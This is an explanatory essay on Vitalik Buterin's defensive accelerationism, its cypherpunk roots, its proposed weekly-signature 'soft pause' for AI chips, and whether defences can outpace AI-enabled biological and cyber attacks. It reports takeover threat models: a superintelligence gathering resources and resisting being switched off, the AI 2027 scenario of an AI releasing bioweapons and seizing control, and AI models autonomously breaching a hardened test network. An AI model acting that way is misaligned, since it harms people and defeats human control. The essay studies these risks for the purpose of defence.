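# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) and its proposal for a hardware-based soft pause on AI

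## Buterin, the cypherpunks and the 2023 argument over the speed of AI

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that people should develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, without handing more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set it out in an essay in November 2023. In January 2025 he proposed a "soft pause" in case legal liability proved too weak a restraint on advanced AI. Manufacturers could build the chips for AI data centres so that they run only while three international bodies sign an approval each week. If the bodies stopped signing, most of the world's AI computing would halt, for a year or two at most.

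Buterin's proposal of a weekly permit for chips seems at odds with the cypherpunk tradition in which he places his work. The cypherpunks were programmers who spread encryption software in the 1990s so that people could keep governments and companies out of their affairs. Whether the permit can fit that tradition depends on what the cypherpunks objected to, and their objection grew out of a technical problem with encryption keys.

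### Keys and who holds them

Until the mid-1970s, hardly anyone outside government control did serious work on cryptography, the science of secret codes. Levy (1993), in *Crypto Rebels*, traces the change to Whitfield Diffie, who as a young man helped run a shared computer system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Passwords protected each user's files, but the administrators kept the passwords. Diffie saw that a subpoena to an administrator would expose everyone's files, because no administrator would go to jail to protect a user. Ordinary codes had a related weakness because sender and receiver needed the same secret key. Either the key had to travel between them, where a spy might intercept it, or a registry had to store everyone's keys.

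In May 1975 Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford found a solution, public-key cryptography. Each person has two mathematically linked keys, and publishes one while keeping the other secret. A stranger can encrypt a message with the published key, and only the secret key will decrypt it. The keys also work in the other direction. The owner can use the secret key to sign a text with a digital signature, a short piece of data that nobody else can produce but anyone can check with the published key. The check confirms who sent the text, and it fails if even one letter has been changed.

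The US government resisted the spread of these methods, chiefly through the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to warn people planning to attend a cryptography symposium that taking part might be unlawful, because American arms regulations listed cryptographic tools alongside tanks and bombers. Export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. Levy explains that firms such as Microsoft and Apple found it unprofitable to make two versions of a product, so they gave American customers the weak version that the rules allowed abroad.

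Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a serious argument for the government side. She warned that without court-ordered interception, encrypted networks would become safe havens for organised crime, and Levy conceded that she had a point. She spoke favourably of a compromise in which users would deposit copies of their secret keys with a third party, who would release them on a judge's order. To the cypherpunks, this third party would be in the same position as Diffie's administrator, and everyone's privacy would again depend on how firmly someone else refused to give it up.

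### What the cypherpunks wanted

Tim May, a physicist who had retired from Intel at 34, and Eric Hughes, a software engineer, founded the cypherpunks in September 1992. The group was small and informal. Levy found around fifteen people at one meeting, though the mailing list often carried more than fifty messages a day.

In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993), Hughes defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals about oneself. Someone can buy a magazine with cash without telling the clerk who she is, and Hughes wanted electronic payments and messages to work the same way. He expected no help from governments or corporations, because both gain by sharing what they know about the people they deal with, so the cypherpunks would write the software themselves and give it away worldwide. He took comfort in knowing that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system, a property that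 a switch for AI chips would deliberately remove.

May (1992) was more extreme. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which he first wrote in 1988, he predicted that untraceable messages and contracts would undercut the state's ability to tax and regulate. He granted many of the state's objections, writing that criminals would use the tools and that anonymous markets might even trade in assassinations, but he thought nothing could stop the technology. He listed "tamper-proof boxes" among the devices that would bring it about, so he did not oppose secure hardware in itself.

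This text does not represent the whole movement. May wrote it quickly and, as he later explained in *Cyphernomicon*, imitated the *Communist Manifesto* for ironic effect. When he sent it to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, he told newcomers that many cypherpunks cared only about privacy, while others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations. Their shared views were narrower than anarchism. They did not want anyone else to hold their keys, and they trusted working code more than promises or laws.

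### Buterin and Ethereum

Buterin, who was born in Russia and grew up in Canada, came to these ideas through digital money. He was writing for *Bitcoin Magazine* by 2013. According to Fortune (2023), he was 19 when he created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain in the world.

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in identical copies. Users submit digitally signed entries. The computers check the signatures, group the entries into blocks, and follow a fixed procedure to agree on which block comes next. Each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry would invalidate the later fingerprints, and comparison with the other copies would reveal the change. Bitcoin uses such a record for payments. Ethereum also stores and runs programs on it, which lets strangers share an application without a company as intermediary.

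Buterin stated his debt to the cypherpunks most directly in *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* (Buterin, 2023), published on 28 December 2023, a month after the d/acc essay. He recalled a part of Berlin where about a dozen shops took Bitcoin, and a libertarian gathering in the forests of New Hampshire where the food stalls did too. Cryptocurrency had then seemed to him part of a wider project for a freer society. He thought the project had faded since about 2017, and he blamed transaction fees above all. People can build many kinds of things on a blockchain when writing an entry costs a tenth of a cent, but only gamblers stay when it costs over $100.

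The values Buterin wanted to restore are demanding. Anyone in the world should be able to take part without permission. An application should keep working even if its developers disappear forever, and no central party should be able to block a particular user. He also asked for credible neutrality, meaning that the basic rules favour nobody and even people who distrust the developers can see this.

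May accepted that anonymity would enable crime, but Buterin hopes to prevent much of it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard illustration uses a colour-blind man and a friend who claims that two balls differ only in colour. The man puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who was bluffing would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man has strong reason to believe that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

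In 2023 residents of Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro, used Zupass to prove their residency without revealing who they were. The system gave each resident only one identity per poll, so nobody could vote twice. Buterin also pointed to payment systems that protect users' privacy while shutting out known bad actors. His version of the cypherpunk programme therefore already allowed for enforcement, as long as no single organisation did it.

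Buterin also conceded that good tools do not spread by themselves. PGP, the free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, had largely failed to get encryption keys to everyone. According to Buterin, cryptocurrency succeeded because it gave millions of people a financial reason to hold a cryptographic key.

### The quarrel over acceleration

The argument that produced d/acc began on 16 October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website. The manifesto praised technology and markets as the engine of human progress (Andreessen, 2023). It ran to 5,221 words (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023), and much of it expressed an aversion to regulation. Andreessen described a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation that spirals upward without end (Fortune,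 2023). He held that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he likened those deaths to murder.

Critics replied quickly. Meyer (2023) called Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" political and utopian, despite Andreessen's denials. A writer at 404 Media thought Andreessen was fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. That is a fair point, but it does not address his charge that slowing AI is a form of murder. The charge holds only if AI saves more lives than it endangers and if waiting would not make it safer, and both points were in dispute.

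Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining popularity in the same months. Its supporters, including a writer using the name "Beff Jezos", wanted technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Their opponents feared superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and some of them wanted development to stop.

The speed of AI development depends a good deal on hardware. Developers use compute, or processing capacity, to train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast body of examples, and then to run it for users. AI chips provide this capacity by carrying out many simple calculations at once, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) observed that the quality of AI had depended heavily on available compute across several generations of AI.

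Buterin's reply to Andreessen, "My techno-optimism", appeared on 27 November 2023 and ran to about 10,000 words. He agreed with more of the manifesto than its critics did. He wrote that a century of rising life expectancy had outweighed even the world wars, and that delaying technology by a decade does enormous harm. He sympathised with e/acc complaints about slow approval of Covid tests and malaria vaccines.

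Buterin disagreed about what steers progress, arguing that markets would not have restored the ozone layer or cleaned the air on their own. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and air became cleaner because people set out to clean it. The ozone example supports him well. His third example, solar power, is more mixed, since by his own account both companies and governments paid for the research that improved the panels.

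He also denied that AI is one more invention like the telephone or the printing press. It is a new kind of mind, he argued, and may overtake ours. Almost any goal gives a superintelligent system reason to gather resources and to protect itself, while humans occupy the resources and might switch it off, so a system with badly chosen goals could end up killing everyone. Buterin called this a speculative, multi-step story that had nevertheless survived more than a decade of scrutiny. (Surviving debate is weaker support than surviving a test, and in 2023 nobody could run the test.)

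Even a friendly superintelligence troubled Buterin, because he expected humans to become something like its pets. He doubted that people could stay in charge just by giving the orders, and compared them to an eight-year-old who legally owns a clever adult. The adult would soon talk the child into signing a release.

The fear closest to cypherpunk concerns was that AI might let a regime rule forever. Past empires could not watch everyone, and their armies needed soldiers who might refuse orders. AI surveillance and robot armies could remove both limits. Buterin therefore distrusted safety plans that put AI in the hands of a small trusted group. OpenAI was a recent example. Its board of five had tried that month to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, would not explain why, and backed down when employees threatened to leave en masse.

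He had also polled his followers on whether they would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. He varied the platform and the proposed monopolist, and a majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and the respondents, many of them technologists, chose themselves, so the results reflect Buterin's own circle more than the public.

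The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) responded within two days in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. He read the essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often see as conflicting, such as going faster and maximising safety.

### The main texts and events

- **27 November 2023:** "My techno-optimism", in which Buterin introduces d/acc.
- **2024:** Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. He pictures humanity on a forking road with a bear behind it, so that standing still is fatal and so is the wrong turning.
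- **November 2024:** d/acc Discovery Day, a full day of talks at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. At the same Devcon Williamson (2024), in *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again*, borrowed Buterin's slogan for a keynote on privacy.
- **5 January 2025:** "d/acc: one year later", which contains the chip proposal.
- **10 July 2025:** "My response to AI 2027", Buterin's answer to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

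## What defensive accelerationism claims

In November 2023 Buterin gave the "d" in d/acc several meanings, including defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". His January 2025 essay, *d/acc*, combined them into one definition, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

"Acceleration" means that Buterin wants more technology soon, which puts him partly on Andreessen's side of the 2023 quarrel. "Differential" means developing some technologies before others. The order matters because a vaccine, for example, does much more good before an outbreak than after it.

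"Defensive" means shifting the offence-defence balance towards protection. The balance is how hard it is to protect against an attack compared with how hard it is to carry one out. For Buterin, an attack is anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to, including scams and spam as well as missiles. He hopes that good defences will leave less need for coercion. If the internet is secure, for instance, governments have less reason to violate people's privacy to pursue hackers.

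"Decentralised" describes who controls a defence, so a large system can still qualify if control of it is distributed. ForkLog reports Buterin's example of Lido, a pool through which owners of Ethereum's currency jointly put up the deposits that secure the network. Lido controls 24% of those deposits, but Buterin does not consider it a threat, because many independent operators run it and its governance is also distributed. Production is usually harder to decentralise than use. A household can own a solar panel, but making one takes a large industrial supply chain.

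"Democratic" adds to "decentralised" the aim of preventing a few participants from dominating collective decisions. During disputes in 2016 and 2017, Ethereum's users could register their opinions through Carbonvote, a poll that weighted each vote by how much of the currency the voter held. Anyone with coins could take part, but a few wealthy holders dominated the result. Buterin wanted later polls to also count other signs of membership.

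### Leaving a part out

Buterin tests the definition by removing one element at a time and looking at the philosophy that remains.

Without its "differential defensive" element, d/acc becomes a decentralised e/acc, in which everyone builds whatever they like. Some people who hold this view call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Buterin grants that this approach may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group one fears most. But where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who offers safety and then stays in charge permanently.

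A milder version relies on many rival AIs to keep one another in check. Buterin doubts this would work because of his experience with Ethereum, where developers try to prevent any single program from running most of the network. The leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% of the network to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce its share. Nielsen is also sceptical, since information markets often end with one winner. Even a stable balance among AIs would not help if AIs as a group became more powerful than humans as a group.

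Without the "decentralized and democratic" element, what remains is safety through central control. At the extreme, Buterin cites a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He finds milder cases in biotechnology, where companies keep their methods closed and resist public scrutiny. His objection is that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and his examples come from Covid:

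- Several major governments funded research that gives viruses new abilities, and this research may have started the pandemic.
- The World Health Organization did not acknowledge for years that the virus spreads through the air.
- Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates led to a political backlash that may last for decades.

These are Buterin's interpretations, and some are better supported than others. The origin of the virus is still in dispute, which Buterin acknowledges by writing "may". The WHO example fits his claim best, because an error by a central institution misled everyone who relied on it. The backlash is evidence that compulsion has drawbacks, but Buterin does not compare them with the deaths that a looser policy might have caused. The examples show that central institutions make serious mistakes, but not that a decentralised response would have made fewer.

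His argument about AI is more direct. He thinks that militaries are the actors most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and that a government that passes safety rules will by default exempt its own military. A central authority would therefore not restrain the most dangerous actor.

Without "acceleration", people would try to slow technological progress or shrink the economy. Buterin objects that delay does harm and that restraint is unstable. He argues that unless a totalitarian power enforces restraint, whoever cheats most while plausibly denying it gets ahead. He allows that restraint sometimes works for a while, and cites nuclear non-proliferation and Europe's healthier food as successes so far.

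Nielsen is more hopeful about restraint. He points out that people gave up asbestos, leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals even though profitable industries depended on them. He also worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He thinks that if such recipes exist, ignorance is probably the only sensible protection, and faster research would erode it. Buterin's objection to slowing down is therefore weaker than his objection to central control, which matters because the soft pause is itself a slowdown.

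### Mountains and steppe

Buterin also makes a political case for defence, arguing that decentralised, democratic and liberal institutions do best where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he argues, people fight until the strongest rules. His main example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult while trade remained easy. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples long lived outside state control. He contrasts these places with the open Eurasian steppe, where terrain gave little protection, and calls it the exact opposite of a governance utopia.

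In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin called such cases "very plausible historical examples", which is about the right level of confidence. They illustrate how a group that is hard to conquer can avoid submitting to a protector. But he picked the cases because they fit, and terrain is only one of many differences between Switzerland and the steppe. A proper test would check whether ease of defence predicts freedom across many regions, including mountainous ones with brutal governments.

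Buterin's own 2025 essay also contains a counterexample. He says that he wants defence like Switzerland's and not like "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle makes defence easy, but it protects the lord who owns it, including from his own peasants. So ease of defence is not enough to produce free institutions, and much depends on who can afford the fortifications. The castle example gives Buterin a better reason than the Swiss one to include "decentralised" in the definition.

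### Four fields of defence

Buterin first divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale, into physical defence and biological defence. He divides the world of bits into cyber defence, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and information defence, where they can't.

For physical defence, he prioritises resilient infrastructure over weapons such as anti-missile systems, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts. For example, solar panels with batteries can supply a town with electricity when the national grid fails.

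Air filtering is one example of biological defence. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which filters in buildings have already reduced transmission before anyone detects the new virus. Pocket testers then find it in the air, and 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. On average, each infected person infects fewer than one other, so the outbreak dies out. The 60% is part of the imagined scenario rather than a research finding, but the logic is sound because filters lower the starting rate of transmission, so fewer people have to change their behaviour to end the outbreak.

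Cyber defence includes the security chips inside phones. Such a chip runs a small, separate operating system that can protect its secrets even after an attacker has taken over the rest of the phone. (The soft pause would depend on a similar component in AI hardware, though there the chip would restrain the machine's owner.)

Information defence deals with cases such as misleading posts, where the two sides disagree about who is misleading whom. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm selects notes that people from across the political spectrum rate as helpful, so one faction can't get a note displayed by numbers alone.

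In 2025 Buterin added an axis from "survive" to "thrive", because safety alone doesn't make a world good. He observed that tools for the two purposes are often similar. The algorithm behind Community Notes resembles that of Polis, a program that helps a divided community find statements its factions agree on. Cheap medical imaging might find tiny blood clots and also help connect brains to computers. He hopes these connections will eventually let humans share in superintelligence instead of being displaced by it.

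The wider scheme is less precise. Buterin had already admitted in 2023 that one could accuse him of shoehorning some social tools into "defence". With "thrive" on the chart, nearly any useful invention fits somewhere on it, so what d/acc excludes depends on the words "defensive" and "decentralised".

### Differential technological development

The idea of favouring protective technologies is older than d/acc. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term in the title to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wanted people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could obtain nanotechnology weapons.

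Someone could accept all this and still favour a surveillance state. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance, because it makes rules easier to enforce. He also included superintelligence, which he hoped would advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before people had defences against nanotechnology. He thought work that helps attack and defence equally was an advantage when "countries we identify as responsible" do it.

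Decentralisation rules out that last step. Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A national camera network might catch terrorists and so pass Bostrom's test, but it would not protect citizens from the government that runs it. Buterin had raised the same worry about e/acc enthusiasm for American weapons, which seemed to him to depend on the strongest power reliably being on the right side.

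Bostrom's definition is more complete in another respect, because it includes slowing dangerous technologies. Buterin later acknowledged that his 2023 essay offered little on this, and he meant his proposals for liability and a soft pause to address it.

### Hard cases

It is hard to classify real technologies as defensive or offensive. Nielsen points out that a missile shield, which looks purely defensive, may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. He has also heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive.

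Satellite internet is a similarly mixed case. Buterin says SpaceX's Starlink network was crucial in keeping Ukraine connected during the war. Families and hospitals can use such a link, but so can soldiers directing an attack. I would count Ukraine's use of it as defensive, but the network is centralised whoever uses it, since one company decides who gets service.

A vaccine platform is a method that lets scientists adapt a vaccine quickly to a new virus. Nielsen notes that a group can turn a vaccine into a weapon by withholding it from others. Buterin's answer is to favour open development. He wants vaccines that local facilities can make and check, and Balvi, a pandemic defence fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, requires the projects it supports to be open source. Openness addresses withholding, but it doesn't stop an attacker from vaccinating his own side before releasing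 a virus, and it might help him do so.

Open-weight AI models fit the goal of decentralisation better than the goal of defence. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without permission. This lets people keep private data at home, but it also lets criminals use the model, and the developer can't recall it. Coinspeaker (2026) reports Buterin's warning that open models can invite attacks on the models themselves. Nielsen doubts that openness spreads control very far. His web browser is open source, but in practice he has to accept what its makers give him, because few people have the skill or time to rewrite one.

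AI that finds flaws in software brings the parts of the definition into conflict. A program's owner can use it to repair a flaw, and an intruder can use it to break in, so much depends on who finds the flaw first. Whether defenders can do so has to be judged from evidence about real attacks. A company could give trusted defenders a head start by restricting access, but it would then be deciding who counts as a defender, which is the kind of central power that Buterin distrusts. Publishing the tool would remove both that power and the head start.

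Buterin accepts that the categories have blurred edges and compares "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they argue over its meaning. This is reasonable for clear cases such as fire-resistant building materials, but less reassuring when funders must choose technologies years before anyone knows how people will use them. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different outlooks assess technologies repeatedly. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects and supports d/acc, says nobody has vetted which projects deliver on their defensive claims and which are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask".

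### Incentives and a voluntary ethos

Even if the labels were clear, developers would still need a reason to choose defensive work. Buterin thinks d/acc has an advantage over campaigns for an AI pause because it gives developers something profitable to build, while the campaigners mostly tell them to stop. Nielsen finds this attractive but doubts that appealing to values can produce enough safety. Safety is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay, so companies earn too little from providing it.

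The market can make a technology safer when its users see the danger and bear it themselves, as air passengers did. After three of the first commercial jets, de Havilland Comets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The market works less well when the harm is slow or falls on strangers. Nielsen estimates that even the makers of Covid vaccines, whose benefit was plain, captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit.

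The problem gets harder over time, because engineers in 2200 will be working long after today's d/acc supporters have died. Religions, markets and democracies have lasted for centuries, so a culture can survive that long, but few do. If offensive or centralised technology offers greater rewards, each generation will have to resist the temptation to build it.

Buterin concedes that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary ways of making a profit, so he proposes better funding for public goods. In a scheme called deep funding, jurors compare two projects and judge which contributed more to a third, and by how much. They are not asked what a project is worth to humanity, because people answer such questions badly. In one well-known study, respondents offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Each juror answers only a small random sample of questions. Anyone can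 submit an AI model to estimate the remaining answers, and the scheme combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers.

In *The political economy of d/acc*, a talk at Devcon, Dourado (2024) argued that economic history is full of public goods that private parties paid for. That answers the claim that only governments can supply them, but it doesn't establish that private parties will fund the particular defences that AI makes urgent, or fund them in time.

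Funding also does little to discourage harmful projects. An earlier scheme on Gitcoin matched small donations with money from a common pool, and Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share. Many users hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to penalise harm than to reward good work. d/acc can therefore raise money for a vaccine but has no comparable way to discourage a weapon, and a developer who ignores its ethos loses little.

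### The 2026 restatement

On 9 February 2026, according to crypto.news, Buterin responded to a suggestion that he should "work on AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Buterin objects that the phrase implies AI can progress in only one direction, so that the only choice is how fast to go. Coinspeaker quotes him as favouring "a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". He proposed tools for using AI models privately and checking their behaviour, and suggested that Ethereum could let AI agents pay one another and settle disputes without a central intermediary.

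Buterin has since also called the defensive side of the idea "sanctuary technologies", meaning free and open-source tools that help people live, work and cooperate while withstanding outside pressure. Blockchain Commons quotes his 3 March post on them. In May he discussed the term with Sophia Dew and Binji Pande in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, an episode of the podcast run by Andreessen's firm.

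## Can defence be made to win against AI-enabled attack?

d/acc makes sense only if protective technology can keep up with the attacks that AI makes possible. Buterin's fullest argument that it can is his reply to *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes that it has made its AI safe. The leading American and Chinese systems come to terms and build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected nearly everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

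Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In the scenario, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, so they could presumably also improve their defences, for example by installing air filters. Buterin expects slower progress, but he accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and asked what would happen if everyone else benefited from it as well as the leading AI.

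Buterin's aim was for an attack to have a high chance of at least partly failing, so that an AI already in a powerful position would not risk one. He did not claim that people would win such a war. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the AI forum LessWrong with passage-by-passage comments. He accepted that a real conflict would be messier than his story, but doubted that this would save anyone, because a power grid that resists hackers would not help France defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. Deterrence works only if the survivors of a first attack can do the attacker some harm, and Buterin says little about how they would.

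### Biology and the arithmetic of an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. As in Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, an outbreak dies out once the number falls below 1. Buterin proposed three ways to lower it, each with a rough multiplier:

- Cleaner air, from filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, would cut transmission by 4x.
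- Tests that reveal an infection almost immediately, so that people know to quarantine, would cut it by 3x.
- A stronger immune response in the airways would cut it by 1.5x.

Together these give 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18x. Buterin put the combined effect at perhaps 10 to 20x and wrote that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, from spreading.

Measles is a hard test, because textbooks usually give it a reproduction number of 12 to 18. Dividing by 18 leaves 0.7 to 1.0, so the claim holds, though at the top of the range each case still infects one other person on average. Dividing by 10, Buterin's lower figure, leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so measles still spreads, though much more slowly than usual. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody starts out immune, the disease eventually infects about 31% of people at a reproduction number of 1.2 and about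 73% at 1.8.

Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that each measure removes its full share of whatever transmission the others leave, but the measures may overlap. Suppose that filters achieve their 4x reduction by stopping all spread in offices, schools and shops, and that the remaining quarter of infections happens at home. Telling infected people to stay at home would then prevent no further infections. Without that 3x reduction, the reproduction number of measles would fall from 18 to 3 rather than to 1.

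Adoption matters even more. If half of all buildings have filters, half of the transmission falls to a quarter and the other half doesn't change, which leaves 62.5% of the original. A 4x measure has become a 1.6x measure. The same averaging applies to the tests and the immune treatment:

| Coverage of each measure | Combined reduction | Measles reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18x | 0.7 to 1.0 |
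| 90% | 11x | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.9x | 4.2 to 6.3 |

Measles would therefore keep spreading even if 90% of people and buildings had all three protections. Coverage of 50% would be enough to stop a less contagious disease with a reproduction number of 2.5, but someone designing a weapon has no reason to choose a disease that barely spreads.

Buterin concedes that people are slow to deploy such defences today, but argues that the technology in the scenario would make it easy. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. The argument holds only if the second-strongest AI is on the side of the people in the buildings, which his critics dispute.

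Buterin makes a better argument about detection. A PCR test, the standard laboratory test for Covid, looks for a known stretch of genetic code, so it can't find a virus that nobody has seen before. Newer methods read whatever genetic material is in a sample. Monitors that use them wouldn't cure anyone, but they would make it hard for a weapon to infect most of the world undetected, which the plot of *AI 2027* requires. They would also need far less coverage than filters, since a few in busy airports could reveal a virus that was infecting whole cities.

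Buterin admits that his measures do not cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. He thinks that neither could deliver a sudden and complete victory. But AI can already help attackers. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices* reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Making a weapon takes much more than a protocol, but several of Buterin's defences are also still under development.

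Buterin says that all of these defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and they must not all be controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control public debate so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition could go either way, since governments might build local, open-source systems or might all come to depend on one contractor such as Palantir. He focuses mostly on the other two because pessimists usually assume they won't be met.

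### Cyberattack and the race to patch

Buterin expects cybersecurity to eventually favour defenders heavily, though many security professionals think that defenders can do no better than patch flaws quickly as people discover them. At first, an attacker who alone has a superb AI bug-finder will discover many flaws. Once everyone has such a tool, a developer can run it on each new version of a program before release, and attackers who run it afterwards will find nothing new. AI can also help with formal verification, in which programmers state exactly what a program must do and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program always does it.

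He expects two kinds of flaw to survive. Some arise because it is hard to state what people want a program to do. Others will persist in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features than improve security. He argues that neither applies when an attacker wants control of "the thing keeping us alive". He seems to dismiss the first kind too quickly. Engineers could prove that only authorised staff can open a valve at a waterworks, but the proof would not stop someone who had stolen an engineer's password.

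Buterin's main evidence is a graph in which bugs per 1,000 lines of code fall over time. The graph came from a survey he had OpenAI's GPT Deep Research compile, so it carries over any errors the tool made in choosing and reading its sources. It also assumes top-quality security techniques, which most software doesn't get. Even if the rate falls, attackers could have as many bugs to look for as before, for example if developers write ten times as much code with a tenth of the bugs per line.

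He also argues that if the 100 million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027*, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, couldn't produce secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a fair challenge to the scenario, but it doesn't establish that the copies would write secure code for us.

AISI rates models by the length of hacking task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take an expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat that trend. The estimate for long tasks is uncertain because only six tasks in the test set take an expert eight hours or more. The newest models completed nearly all of those, so the test could no longer measure their limits.

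AISI then built harder tests, including Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. On 1 December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

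The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC told organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

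Few organisations can work at that speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on defence. In April 2026 it held its Mythos Preview model back from general release and let about 50 partners search their own software with it first. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before. Business customers using a separate tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

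Maintainers of open-source software, which underlies much of the internet, were far slower. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the delay was normal, because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the companies were quick because they were repairing their own code, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

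The backlog of unpatched flaws has since grown. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public dashboard as listing 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches on 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months, Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every patch that came out. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in all, most of which still awaited human review.

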